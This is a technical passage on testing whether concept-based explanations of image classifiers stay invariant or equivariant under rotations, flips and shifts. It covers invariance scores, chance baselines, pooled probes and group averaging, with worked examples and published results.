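These scores describe inner layers and do not establish how much the predictions change. The method tracks activity at each location, so a layer could score low even if the average over its locations, which the classifier may use, hardly changes. The absolute values are also hard to interpret because wi and vi refer to two separately fitted sets of patterns, so comparing 0.41 with 0.28 is more informative than either number alone. Still, the scores suggest that a slight tilt can noticeably change the activations that a probe on one of these layers receives.

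The vision transformer's low scores may not reflect a limit of transformers in general. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 3D point clouds, which are sets of points in space that describe an object. After training on a limited number of transformed copies of each object, the transformers were approximately invariant to rotations, shifts and changes of size, even beyond the range they had been trained on. The researchers left images to future work, and the result may not carry over to them, because rotating a photograph changes the contents of the patches that a vision transformer reads, while rotating a point cloud changes only the coordinates of its points.

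When a prediction depends on orientation, a faithful explanation has to reflect that. Suppose a self-explaining network gives "fire engine" an output of 1.6 for the upright picture and 0.4 for the upside-down one. At least one concept score or relevance must differ between the two pictures, but not necessarily the "wheel" score.

Crabbé and van der Schaar accept this limit. They write that explanations of an imperfectly invariant model should not be exactly invariant, though they expect the explanations of a nearly invariant model to change only a little. They also warn against assuming that explanations change in proportion to the model's predictions, since in their experiments some explanations changed a lot while the predictions stayed nearly the same.

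### Transformations that change the concept

The assumption that a transformation preserves an image's content can also fail. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Kvinge and colleagues left the 9s out of their set of rotated digits because this resemblance would have lowered the models' accuracy. If the "6" score is invariant under half turns, a 6 and its upside-down copy must have the same score, so the score cannot separate sixes from nines. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests models on half turns because they often change the meaning of visual text in a way that is easy to verify.

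Exact invariance under 10-degree turns is also too strong a requirement, even though a slightly tilted 6 is still a 6. If h(gx) = h(x) for every image x, where g is a 10-degree turn, then repeating the turn never changes the score. After 18 turns, the 6 is upside down and still has the same score. The requirement must therefore either apply only to nearly upright digits or allow the score to change a little with each turn, which would make it a form of stability rather than invariance.

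*Prediction of Geometric Transformation on Cardiac MRI via Convolutional Neural Network* (2022) provides an example of the same distinction. The network had to identify how a heart scan had been flipped or rotated, so flipping a training image or giving it a quarter turn would have changed the correct answer. The researchers considered a tilt of about 10 degrees acceptable because it leaves the answer unchanged and imitates the slight skew that real scans can have.

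Scores for closely related concepts can need to respond differently to rotation. A photograph of horizontal stripes might score 0.9 for "striped", 0.9 for "horizontal stripes" and 0.1 for "vertical stripes". After a quarter turn, "striped" should still score 0.9, but the scores for "horizontal stripes" and "vertical stripes" should swap. A model forced to keep all three scores the same could not tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones.

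For images of text, the answer depends on whether the concept is the presence of letters or their meaning. A mirror image of the word "FIRE" still contains lettering, but it no longer reads "FIRE". *Optimizing the AI Development Process by Providing the Best Support Environment* (2023) repeats a 2019 survey's advice against flipping training images for text recognition, and gives handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers as examples. *Image Augmentation Techniques for Mammogram Analysis* notes that the top and bottom of an image are not always interchangeable.

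A mistake about orientation can be more serious in medicine. The heart normally lies mostly on the left side of the chest. In dextrocardia, a rare condition, it lies on the right with its axis pointing the other way. A normal chest X-ray flipped from left to right therefore appears to show dextrocardia.

In dextrocardia, the heart's outer side wall and the wall between its two halves have exchanged places. *Myocardial Perfusion Spect Imaging in Dextrocardia*, a case report about scans of blood flow in the heart muscle, describes how doctors who overlook the condition, and software designed for the normal arrangement, can report a defect in a healthy wall.

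A heart on the right side of the chest does not always indicate dextrocardia. *Implantable cardioverter-defibrillator in a patient with dextrocardia situs inversus* distinguishes dextrocardia from dextroposition, in which the heart is in the right half of the chest but its axis is aligned normally. A detector for "heart on the right" should respond to both conditions, and a detector for "mirrored heart" only to dextrocardia. Moving the heart sideways in the picture would imitate dextroposition, and flipping the picture would imitate dextrocardia.

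Developers of chest X-ray models nevertheless use flips in training. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) flips images with probability one half in its heaviest training setting but does not flip them in its light setting. *Improved swin transformer-based thorax disease classification with optimal feature selection* describes flipping X-rays horizontally or vertically regardless of their orientation. Flipping may do little harm if the model only detects a disease that can affect either lung. If the model also has a "heart on the right" concept, the flipped images need new labels for it.

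Mirroring a picture can be harmless for one concept and wrong for another. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a model that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Left and right retinas are approximately mirror images, so the researchers could flip every right eye to look like a left one. This improved the predictions, because which eye it was had no bearing on the person's sex. The same flip would make it impossible to learn the concept "right eye".

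### Choosing the transformations for each concept

These cases suggest that we can decide what invariance to require for a concept by collecting all the transformations that never change whether it is present. These transformations always form a group, because applying one after another, or undoing one, also leaves the correct label unchanged for every image.

Every combination of flips and quarter turns of a square image can be built from one quarter turn and one flip. If careful annotators would give the same label after each of these, the concept should be invariant under all eight resulting transformations. If either changes the label, the remaining transformations need separate checks. For example, "horizontal stripes" no longer applies after a quarter turn but still applies after a half turn.

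The table applies this to the eight transformations. The number in the last column includes leaving the image as it is.

| Concept | Transformations that preserve it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "Wheel" or "striped" | All rotations and flips | 8 |
| "Horizontal stripes" | Half turn, left-right flip, top-bottom flip | 4 |
| "Stroke rising to the right" | Half turn, flips across either diagonal | 4 |
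| "Heart on the normal side of the body" | All rotations | 4 |
| "Heart in the right half of the picture" | Top-bottom flip | 2 |
| "The digit 6" | None | 1 |

The two heart concepts have different groups because one refers to the body and the other to the picture. A doctor can rotate an upside-down X-ray and see a normal heart, but rotating a mirrored X-ray cannot correct it. Someone who defines a concept of position or direction has to choose its frame of reference before anyone can test it.

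Most models have many concepts, which may have different groups. Transforming the training images while keeping all the concept labels is safe only for transformations that leave every label correct. For a model with the concepts "wheel", "horizontal stripes" and "stroke rising to the right", half turns are safe, but quarter turns and flips are not.

Another option is to skip a transformation only where it would cause an error. *SIGMA* (2026) does this for a system that locates the part of an image edited according to a written instruction. The original training flipped half of the images but left the instructions unchanged, so an instruction about an object on the left could be paired with an image showing that object on the right. About 5.7% of the instructions named a side, so about 2.9% of the training samples could contain this contradiction. The corrected procedure flips only images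 whose instructions do not name a side.

Choosing a group requires knowing what the concept is, which is seriously difficult when a network has learned the concept without labels. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a direction whose highest-scoring images all show upright dog faces. The direction could stand for "dog face" or for "upright dog face". If its score collapses after a half turn, the network has failed if the concept is "dog face" but behaved correctly if it is "upright dog face". The training images may not settle which it is, since ImageNet contains very few upside-down dogs, as Kvinge and colleagues note. The rotation test then helps determine what the concept means, so it cannot also show that the network represents the concept badly.

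### The same prediction from different concepts

The activations in a model's inner layers may change even if its prediction stays the same and the transformation preserves the concept. A network might recognise an upright fire engine mainly by its ladder and an upside-down one mainly by its wheels, and reach the same probability both times. A faithful explanation would then differ between the two pictures.

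Kvinge and colleagues prove the general point with a small example. The function f(a, b) = (a + b)/2 gives the same result when its inputs trade places. One way to compute it is to turn (a, b) into (2a, b), and then turn the resulting pair (p, q) into (p + 2q)/4. For the picket fence's edge scores, (0.9, 0.2), the first step gives (1.8, 0.2). After a quarter turn, the edge scores are (0.2, 0.9) and the first step gives (0.4, 0.9). The output is 0.55 in both cases, but the intermediate pairs differ by more than a swap.

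The original network with two edge detectors is a counterexample to the conclusion about explanations. Its output, max(h1, h2), is 0.9 for the fence in every position. The concept "more vertical than horizontal" has the direction v = (1, −1), and the sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues checks whether a small step along v raises the output. The step raises the output for the upright fence, where h1 is the larger score, and lowers it for the turned fence, where h2 is larger, so the sensitivities are 1 and −1. Both results describe the network correctly, although its prediction is the same for the two pictures.

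Crabbé and van der Schaar do prove a guarantee for concept scores, but it assumes more than an invariant prediction. Let h(x) be the activations of some layer, and let c be any rule that turns these activations into concept scores. If h is invariant, then for every transformation g

c(h(gx)) = c(h(x)).

The proof takes one line because the rule c receives exactly the same numbers in both cases. It holds for both the linear probes that produce concept activation vectors and more complicated concept classifiers. The paper therefore recommends placing concept classifiers on invariant layers.

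An equivariant layer does not guarantee that the score stays the same, because the concept classifier receives the transformed activations ρ(g)h(x) when the image is rotated. A linear probe with direction v gives the original image a score of v · h(x) and the rotated copy a score of v · ρ(g)h(x). These scores are equal for all possible activations only if ρ(g)ᵀv = v, where ρ(g)ᵀ is the transpose of ρ(g). For the two edge detectors under a quarter turn, the probe must therefore give both detectors the same weight.

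Ordinary training does not require a probe to meet this condition. If the example images for "edge" mostly show upright fences and buildings, the probe might learn weights of 0.6 for vertical edges and 0.4 for horizontal ones. The upright fence then scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the turned fence scores 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe detects the "edge" concept only in the upright picture.

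Crabbé and van der Schaar regard a probe as faulty if its score changes when the image is rotated, because the equivariant layer contains the information needed to give both images the same score. This criticism is fair for an "edge" probe but not for a "vertical edge" probe, whose score should change when the image is rotated.

By the same one-line proof, every concept classifier on an invariant layer must give the same score to all versions of an image, so none of them can detect "horizontal stripes" or "heart in the right half of the picture". Detecting such concepts requires a layer that still records orientation or position.

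Suitable invariant layers may also be hard to find. Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits until they were more than 98% accurate. Their measurements suggest that the final layers produced the invariance, while the earlier ones did not become noticeably more equivariant during training. Anything computed only from an exactly invariant layer is also invariant, but these networks were only approximately invariant, so a small difference in the activations can still move a concept score across a threshold.

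### Describing a model and improving it

Someone who works with concept explanations may want to report what a model does, or may want a model whose concepts behave as people expect. These aims conflict when rotating an image changes the model's response but not whether people would say the concept is present.

Suppose a classifier gives "fire engine" a probability of 0.95 for the upright picture and 0.40 for the upside-down one, while a "wheel" probe scores them 0.9 and 0.3. Averaging the two "wheel" scores and reporting 0.6 for both pictures would make the explanation look stable, but it would hide a possible reason for the drop in the prediction. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier will handle rotated photographs needs to see that the "wheel" score falls to 0.3. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore advise making an explanation invariant only when the model it explains is invariant.

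The low score is still a problem if "wheel" is supposed to mean a wheel in any position. Fixing it requires changing the model, and a new concept detector does that only if the model uses the detector's scores to predict the label. In a concept bottleneck model, making all the concept scores invariant also makes the label invariant. In a self-explaining network, the relevances must be constrained as well. Replacing a probe with an invariant one changes only the explanation, so the classifier stays as sensitive to rotation as before.

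## Measuring whether a concept survives a transformation

If the score for "wheel" is meant to stay the same under quarter turns, one can test this by rotating pictures and counting how often the score changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar define an invariance score that summarises these comparisons. This invariance score is simple to compute, but people can easily misread it because a detector that never finds a wheel in any picture gets a perfect result.

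### The invariance score and its equivariance twin

Let e(x) be the explanation of image x, and let g1 to gm be the transformations in the group, including the one that leaves the image alone. The invariance score is the average similarity between the explanation of the image and the explanation of each of its copies:

Inv(x) = [s(e(g1x), e(x)) + … + s(e(gmx), e(x))] / m.

For yes/no concepts, the similarity s is the share of concepts on which the two explanations agree. Suppose a model looks for "wheel", "striped" and "ladder" in the four positions of the fire engine.

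| Turn | "Wheel" | "Striped" | "Ladder" | Agreement with the upright picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The score is (1 + 2/3 + 1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.83. But the first row compares the upright picture with itself, so it always contributes a 1. Without that row, the average is 0.78.

This free 1 raises the score most for small groups. If every concept changes under every transformation except the identity, the score is still 0.5 for a group with a single flip and 0.25 for the four quarter turns, but only 0.01 for 100 shifts. Scores for different groups are therefore comparable only without the free 1, which one can remove by computing (m·Inv − 1)/(m − 1).

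The score also depends on which copy counts as the original. If the original had shown the same fire engine turned by 90 degrees, the four agreements would have been 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, giving a score of 0.67. Kvinge and colleagues avoid this in their invariance measure by comparing each copy with the average over the orbit, so all copies of an image get the same result.

When an explanation consists of real numbers, Crabbé and van der Schaar use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. They argue that the scale of importance scores does not matter, because doubling them all preserves their order and proportions. For concept scores, however, scale often matters. If rotating an image by 90 degrees halves every score, the cosine similarity is still 1, although several concepts may have fallen below the threshold for "present". With only one concept,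 the cosine similarity between any two positive scores is 1, even if "wheel" falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The difference between the scores is a better measure here.

The equivariance score compares the explanation of each copy with the explanation one would expect for it:

Equiv(x) = [s(e(g1x), ρ(g1)e(x)) + … + s(e(gmx), ρ(gm)e(x))] / m.

Suppose a model correctly labels a picture (1, 0) for the concepts "horizontal stripes" and "vertical stripes". After a quarter turn, the correct label is (0, 1). Over the four turns, the model's invariance score is only 0.5, but its equivariance score is 1 because ρ(g) accounts for this swap.

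Crabbé and van der Schaar use the equivariance score mainly for saliency maps, which should move with the image. They show examples with clothing pictures in which shifting the image barely changed the prediction, but the similarity between the expected and actual saliency maps was between 0.06 and 0.21. These examples use Gradient SHAP, which compares the image with random reference images that do not shift with it.

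For a large group, such as the 50,176 wrap-around shifts of a 224 by 224 image, an analyst can average over a random sample of transformations instead of all of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar calculate that with 1,000 images and 50 sampled transformations each, the chance of an error above 0.02 is below 1 in 10,000. Their formula assumes independent draws, so the analyst should draw new transformations for each image.

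### How concept detectors scored on images

Crabbé and van der Schaar evaluated concept detectors on three image datasets, with 500 test images from each.

| Dataset | Pictures | Transformations tested | Model | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Grey 28 by 28 pictures of clothing, 10 classes | 100 shifts | All-CNN | "Top", "shoe" |
| CIFAR100 | Colour 32 by 32 pictures of objects, 100 classes | 8 flips and rotations | WideResNet | "Aquatic", "people", "vehicle" |
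| STL10 | Colour 96 by 96 pictures of objects, 10 classes | 8 flips and rotations | WideResNet | Two, including "vehicle" |

The All-CNN is a small convolutional network that is exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts. Its filters treat opposite edges of the picture as neighbours, and after the last convolutional layer it averages each channel over all positions. The researchers added a black border of 10 pixels on every side so that shifts would not cut up the clothes. They then moved each picture by 0 to 9 pixels in both directions. (These 100 shifts are not quite a group, since a shift of 9 followed by a shift of 1 is a shift of 10, but they all belong to the larger group of wrap-around shifts.)

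The WideResNets have filters designed for flips and 45-degree rotations, although training can partly break the resulting invariance. The test used only flips and 90-degree rotations because rotating an image by 45 degrees would have added artifacts.

They trained two kinds of concept detector on each model, using 200 example images. One was the linear probe that gives a concept activation vector. The other, the concept activation region, replaces the probe's flat boundary between "present" and "absent" with a curved one. They trained both on an equivariant layer and an invariant one. In the All-CNN, the equivariant layer is the last convolutional layer, and the invariant layer comes just after the averaging.

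For the exactly invariant models, both kinds of detector had invariance scores of 1 on invariant layers, as the theory requires, and lower scores on equivariant layers. The low scores on the clothing pictures are unsurprising, because the equivariant layer outputs 128 channels on a 48 by 48 grid, or 294,912 numbers, and training on 200 pictures of centred clothes does little to make a linear classifier weight the same feature equally at every position. This result supports the paper's third guideline, which is to use invariant layers.

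The paper plots the concept detectors' scores without printing their values, but it does print values for a related method, representation similarity. This method explains a prediction by comparing the image's activations with those of training images. Each comparison is a dot product, so it works like a linear probe whose direction is the activations of one training image. On the WideResNet trained on STL10, with new images from the CINIC-10 dataset, representation similarity had an invariance score of 0.64 on the equivariant layer and 0.98 on the invariant one. Excluding the guaranteed score of 1, these become 0.59 and 0.98. The choice of layer can therefore change the score considerably, although these scores are cosine similarities and not directly comparable with agreement on yes/no concepts.

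The concepts in this evaluation were also unusually easy. The researchers derived the concept labels from the class labels, so every truck counts as a "vehicle". A network that recognises trucks in any position already has most of what it needs to recognise vehicles in any position. The experiment did not test concepts such as "wheel" or "striped", which can be present in some pictures of a class and absent from others.

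### Models that are only approximately invariant

The guarantee for invariant layers does not extend to the WideResNets, because they are only approximately invariant. Explanations of these models were clearly less robust, with the largest drop for saliency maps. As one WideResNet trained, its predictions stayed almost invariant, but the gradients of its output with respect to the pixels lost their equivariance. Kim and colleagues' test of concept importance also uses gradients, though with respect to a layer's activations, so it may be affected too.

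Choosing a better layer can improve invariance only slightly. SimplEx is a method that approximates an image's activations by a weighted mixture of training images' activations. On the same CINIC-10 pictures, its invariance score rose only from 0.83 at the equivariant layer to 0.87 at the supposedly invariant one.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also deliberately weakened the clothing model's invariance by removing the averaging over positions and passing the full grid of activations to the next layer. They trained one version on randomly shifted pictures and another on unshifted ones. The version trained on shifted pictures was almost invariant, but its saliency maps still did not reliably shift with the pictures.

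These results led to their fifth guideline, which is not to assume that explanations change in proportion to predictions. An explanation method that passes the test on an exactly invariant model may fail on an approximately invariant one. Most image models in use are approximately invariant, so the method needs to be tested again on each new model.

A test of stability to small changes cannot replace a test of equivariance. On heartbeat recordings, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the equivariance of five saliency methods with their sensitivity, meaning the largest change in the explanation when no input value changes by more than 0.02. More sensitive explanations tended to be less equivariant, but the correlations were only weak to moderate, from −0.23 to −0.62.

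### Augmentation robustness and its chance level

The yes/no version of the invariance score misses any change that does not cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a "dog" score that falls from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as unchanged. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, therefore measure the change in the activations themselves. Let v be a concept activation vector scaled to length 1, and let Δz be the difference between an image's activations before and after the transformation. Their augmentation-robustness score is

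R = 1 − mean of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖,

where the mean is over the test images. The fraction is the absolute cosine of the angle between Δz and v. R is 1 if the transformation changes the activations only at right angles to the concept's direction, and 0 if it changes them only along that direction.

The experiment used ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and 148 object concepts such as "building", "dog" and "car". Each probe was trained on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. The transformations were a left-right flip, conversion to greyscale, added noise, and replacing everything around the object with a random background.

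Nearly all the scores were above 0.9, but even a meaningless vector gets a score near 1, because almost any two directions in a space with many dimensions are close to perpendicular. The paper gives no chance level for R, so the one below is a new calculation, not a published result.

The cosine between a random direction in d dimensions and a fixed Δz has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. When d is large, the cosine is approximately normal, so its average absolute value is about √(2/(πd)). The probes read the output of the first block in ResNet50's final stage, which has 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid for a standard 224 by 224 image. With d = 100,352, the average absolute cosine is about 0.0025, so a random direction scores about 0.9975.

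The table compares this value with the published scores for three kinds of probe. The second takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and the third learns to match outlines of the object.

| Direction | Flip | Grey | Noise | New background | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.938 | 82.9% |
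| Difference of averages | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.963 | 0.908 | 80.4% |
| Trained on outlines | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 63.3% |
| Random direction (calculated) | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | 50% |

Every trained probe scores below chance, so ranking directions by R alone would put a useless one first. Among the trained probes, the one with the highest R is also the least accurate. The low scores do not make the probes worse than random directions, because a useful probe has to point in a direction along which real images differ, and transformations are likely to change the activations along such directions too.

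The background test shows how much a high value can hide. The linear classifier's R was 0.938, yet its accuracy on images with new backgrounds was 55.1%, barely better than guessing. (Pasting an object onto a random background also makes an unnatural picture, which may explain part of the drop.)

The distance from 1 is more informative than R itself. For the linear classifier, 1 − R is 0.011 for flips, about four times the chance value, and 0.062 for new backgrounds, about 25 times. But each kind of probe needs its own baseline. A probe that first sums each channel over the grid has only 2,048 free weights, and random directions of that kind have an R of about 0.982 on the summed activations.

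R also doesn't measure how large the change is. Suppose a flip changes the activations by a distance of 40 and the fraction is 0.011. The concept score then moves by 0.44, which would be negligible if images with the concept scored 20 points higher than images without it, but serious if they scored only 0.5 higher. R is also undefined for an exactly invariant layer, because Δz is zero.

### Comparing transformations with real differences between images

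In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues describe a measure that deals with the problem of scale. They designed it for single units of a network, but it works equally well for a concept score. The scores go in a table with one row per image and one column per transformation. The numbers below are invented "wheel" scores for three images.

| Picture | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
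|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bicycle | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lake | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The variance within each row comes from the transformations and averages 0.009 here. The variance within each column comes from differences between pictures and averages 0.147. The normalised variance is the first average divided by the second, or about 0.06. A value of 0 means exact invariance, and a value of 1 means turning a picture changes the score about as much as swapping it for a different picture.

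If a detector never responds, both averages are zero and the ratio is undefined. Quiroga and colleagues set the ratio to 1 by convention in this case, which keeps the detector from counting as invariant.

### Ways in which a test can mislead

The dead detector is an extreme case of a common problem, in which a network appears invariant because it is unresponsive. Kvinge and colleagues found that the final outputs of an untrained network changed less under rotation than those of networks trained on rotated digits. They suspect that the untrained network responds very little to any input. A detector that outputs "no wheel" for every picture has an invariance score of 1 for a similar reason, but its accuracy is only 50% on a test set in which half the pictures contain wheels. Reporting accuracy on the transformed images alongside the invariance score reveals both failures.

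Averaging over many concepts can hide a complete failure. Suppose a model has 100 concepts, of which five are present in a typical image. It finds all five in the upright picture and none after any turn. The explanations still agree on the 95 absent concepts, so the invariance score for quarter turns is (1 + 3 × 0.95)/4 = 0.96. In the fire engine example, "striped" was absent throughout and raised the average in the same way. It is safer to report each concept separately, using only images that contain it, and to count how often the detector loses it. For a whole list of concepts, one can divide the number found in both pictures by the number found in either, which gives 0 for every turn in this example.

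Averages over the group have a similar weakness. If a detector works perfectly in three positions and fails completely in the fourth, it still finds 75% of the wheels. Studies should therefore report the result for the worst position alongside the average.

Rotations by angles other than quarter turns also blur the picture and cut off its corners. At 45 degrees, about 17% of a square picture falls outside the frame, leaving empty corners of the same total area. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that these artifacts build up from layer to layer, which would explain why a network designed for 45-degree turns became less equivariant in its deeper layers.

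When a test has to include such rotations, a control can separate the effect of the damage from the effect of the turn. To make the control, the tester rotates the picture by 30 degrees and then rotates it back. The control is upright but has lost the same parts of the scene as the turned picture. Suppose "wheel" scores 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the turned picture. If it scores 0.65 on the control, most of the drop comes from the damage; if it scores 0.88, most of the drop comes from the turn. The control is rotated twice, so it is a little blurrier than the turned picture and may slightly overstate the effect of the damage.

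Shifts cause problems at the edges of an image. Quiroga and colleagues point out that when every picture has a centred object on a black background, units near the border receive only black input until a shift moves part of the object there. Their response then reflects the unfamiliar input more than the concept. A black border like the one Crabbé and van der Schaar added prevents shifts from cutting off the object. In a photograph, the border would introduce a sharp edge, so the unshifted picture needs the border too.

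A concept score can also survive a transformation because the detector responds to something else in the image that the transformation preserves. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this risk by training probes without any images of the target concept. For "horse", they collected images without horses that a normal probe wrongly accepted, then trained a second probe to pick out those images. Over all 148 concepts, these second probes were right about the original concept 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the normal ones. A probe that has learned "pasture" instead of "horse" will easily pass a flip test, because flipping the image leaves the pasture recognizable. Testing on horses in unusual places, and on pastures without horses, can catch this mistake.

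Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that a robustness measure loses its diagnostic value once training has targeted the same transformation. A detector trained on rotated pictures may score well on other rotated pictures without having learned a more general concept of a wheel. A good score on new images is still what the user needs to know if the detector will only ever encounter quarter turns. To check for the more general concept, the test should include transformations that training left out, such as flips, and pictures of a different kind. When Kvinge and colleagues took networks trained on rotated digits and tested them on other kinds of images, the learned invariance carried over only mildly.

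The choice of distance measure can reverse a comparison. Using Euclidean distance, Kvinge and colleagues found that the inner features of networks designed for rotation were more invariant than those of ordinary networks trained on rotated digits. They found the opposite using cosine similarity, measured relative to the typical similarity between different images. An analyst should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, and base it on how people will use the concept score. If the model applies a threshold to the score, for instance, the analyst should measure how often the transformation moves the score across it.

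### A test for one concept and one group

The following procedure puts these precautions together for the concept "wheel" and the four quarter turns.

1. Define the concept and check the group. Ask people to label a sample of turned pictures without showing them the originals. If their answers change with the turn, the group is wrong for this concept.
2. Collect at least 200 pictures with wheels and 200 without, none of them used to train the model or the detector. Include wheels in unusual places and roads without vehicles. Even with 200 pictures, an observed loss rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 9%.
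3. Choose the detector's threshold on a separate set of pictures, and decide what result will count as a pass. One might require that no turn lowers accuracy by more than two percentage points or makes the detector lose more than 5% of the wheels it found in the original pictures.
4. Measure accuracy on the original pictures. If it is close to 50%, stop, because the invariance of such a detector means nothing.
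5. Make the three turned copies of each picture by moving pixels, without any averaging. For angles other than quarter turns, add the rotate-and-rotate-back control.
6. Record the "wheel" score and the model's prediction for every copy, in a table with one row per picture and one column per turn.
7. For each turn except 0 degrees, report the accuracy and the share of wheels lost, and name the worst turn. Then compute the normalised variance over the whole table.
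8. Run random directions from the same layer through the same steps. They may be as invariant as the detector, but they should be much less accurate.
9. Retrain the detector several times on new example images and repeat the test, since a single probe may pass or fail by luck. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole pictures with all their copies, because four copies of one picture are not four independent observations.
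10. If training included quarter turns, repeat the test with flips, which also preserve "wheel".
11. Compare the changes in the score with the changes in the prediction. If both fall when the picture turns, the detector may be describing the model correctly, and the model itself needs attention. If the score falls while the prediction stays the same, check whether the model really relies on a different concept in that position before blaming the detector.

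## Building invariance into the concept detector

Suppose the "wheel" probe fails the test because its score drops when the fire engine moves to another part of the picture. An analyst can repair the probe without changing the network, either by restricting the probe's weights or by averaging its scores over transformed copies of the image. Restricting the weights makes the probe exactly invariant only if the network's activations move with the image. Downsampling and padding, both common in convolutional networks, interfere with that movement.

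### One weight per channel

Let z(c, p) be the activation of channel c at position p in a convolutional layer. An ordinary linear probe gives each activation its own weight v(c, p), so its score can depend on where a feature appears.

For the ResNet50 layer that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied, such a probe has 100,352 weights but is trained on only 100 images. Their probes separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Perfect separation is weak evidence that a probe is good, because with so many weights, many directions fit the same images, including some that depend on where the concept appeared.

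A pooled probe rules these directions out by giving each channel the same weight at every position, v(c, p) = α(c). The weight then comes out of the inner sum:

score = Σc Σp v(c, p) z(c, p) = Σc α(c) [Σp z(c, p)] = Σc α(c) s(c).

The score depends only on the channel sums s(c). If a shift moves the activations around the grid without changing their values, each sum stays the same, and so does the score. The probe now has 2,048 weights to learn instead of 100,352.

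Take a single channel on a 2 by 2 grid, with an activation of 3 at the top left and zeros elsewhere. A probe with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) gives a score of 3. If the feature moves to any other position, the score is 0. A probe with a weight of 0.5 at every position gives 1.5 both times. (Both sets of weights have length 1, so the comparison is fair.)

The sum still depends on the size of the feature. If the wheel grows to fill two positions, each with an activation of 3, the pooled score doubles from 1.5 to 3. Taking the largest activation in each channel instead of the sum would avoid this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect that to work well but did not test it.

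### What pooling changed in ResNet50

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested each probe on 100 images with the concept and 100 without, and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows the averages for their linear classifier and for the probe that learns to match the object's outline. "Evidence on the object" is the share of positive contributions to the score that comes from inside the object's outline.

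| Measure | Classifier, standard | Classifier, pooled | Outlines, standard | Outlines, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.829 | 0.848 | 0.633 | 0.728 |
| Accuracy on new backgrounds | 0.551 | 0.571 | 0.590 | 0.607 |
| Evidence on the object | 0.161 | 0.186 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| Robustness to flips | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Robustness to greyscale | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
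| Robustness to noise | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Robustness to new backgrounds | 0.938 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.993 |

Pooling made the classifier about two percentage points more accurate, both on ordinary images and on images with new backgrounds. These gains are several times larger than the variation between repeats, which was about half a point. A pooled probe is also smaller and faster than a standard one. But its accuracy on new backgrounds was 57.1%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

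Pooling did not improve the classifier's robustness to greyscale, where the drop from 0.982 to 0.980 is within the variation between repeats. This makes sense, because removing the colour from a picture does not move anything in it.

The rise from 0.989 to 0.995 for flips is not clear evidence of progress, because a random direction already scores about 0.9975 on the full grid and pooling changes that chance level. A pooled probe responds only to changes in the channel sums, while the robustness score divides by the total change on the grid. A flip moves a lot of activity from one side to the other, so the total change is large, but the sums may barely change. Even a random pooled direction would therefore score well.

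How well can be estimated. Let Δz be the change on the 7 by 7 grid and Δs the change in the channel sums. A random pooled direction should then score about

R = 1 − 0.018 · ‖Δs‖ / (7‖Δz‖),

where the fraction lies between 0 and 1. Chance is thus somewhere between 0.982 and 1, depending on how much the sums change. The published results do not include this fraction, so nobody can tell from them whether 0.995 is better or worse than chance. The gains in accuracy are better evidence for pooling than the gains in robustness.

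Unlike a shift, a flip turns a left-facing dog into a right-facing one, which may activate a different channel. The score then stays the same only if the probe gives both channels the same weight, which pooling over positions does not require.

### An invariant score for the wrong concept

A probe can be invariant and still detect the wrong concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes without any images of the target concept. These probes were 74% accurate, against 81% for normal probes, and pointed in similar directions to the normal ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the normal probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

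That experiment used standard probes, but pooling would not remove the problem. A channel that responds to grass has the same sum wherever the grass is, so a pooled "horse" probe could still rely on that channel. Pooling removes only accidental cues that depend on position, such as "brown patch in the lower left".

Some evidence suggests that pooling helps a little with related concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test to see which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the concept "dog" supports. With pooled probes, "dog" had less effect on other animal classes, such as primates, than with standard probes, and the different kinds of probe agreed more closely.

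### Averaging over a group

Pooling over positions deals with shifts. For rotations and flips, Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a more general method, which is to compute the explanation for every transformed copy of the image and take the mean:

e_inv(x) = [e(g1x) + … + e(gmx)] / m.

This is invariant because replacing x with a transformed copy kx only reorders the terms of the sum. The terms become e(g1kx), …, e(gmkx), and each product gik is also a member of the group. No two products are equal, because undoing k would then make two of the original transformations equal. The m products are therefore the m members of the group in a different order.

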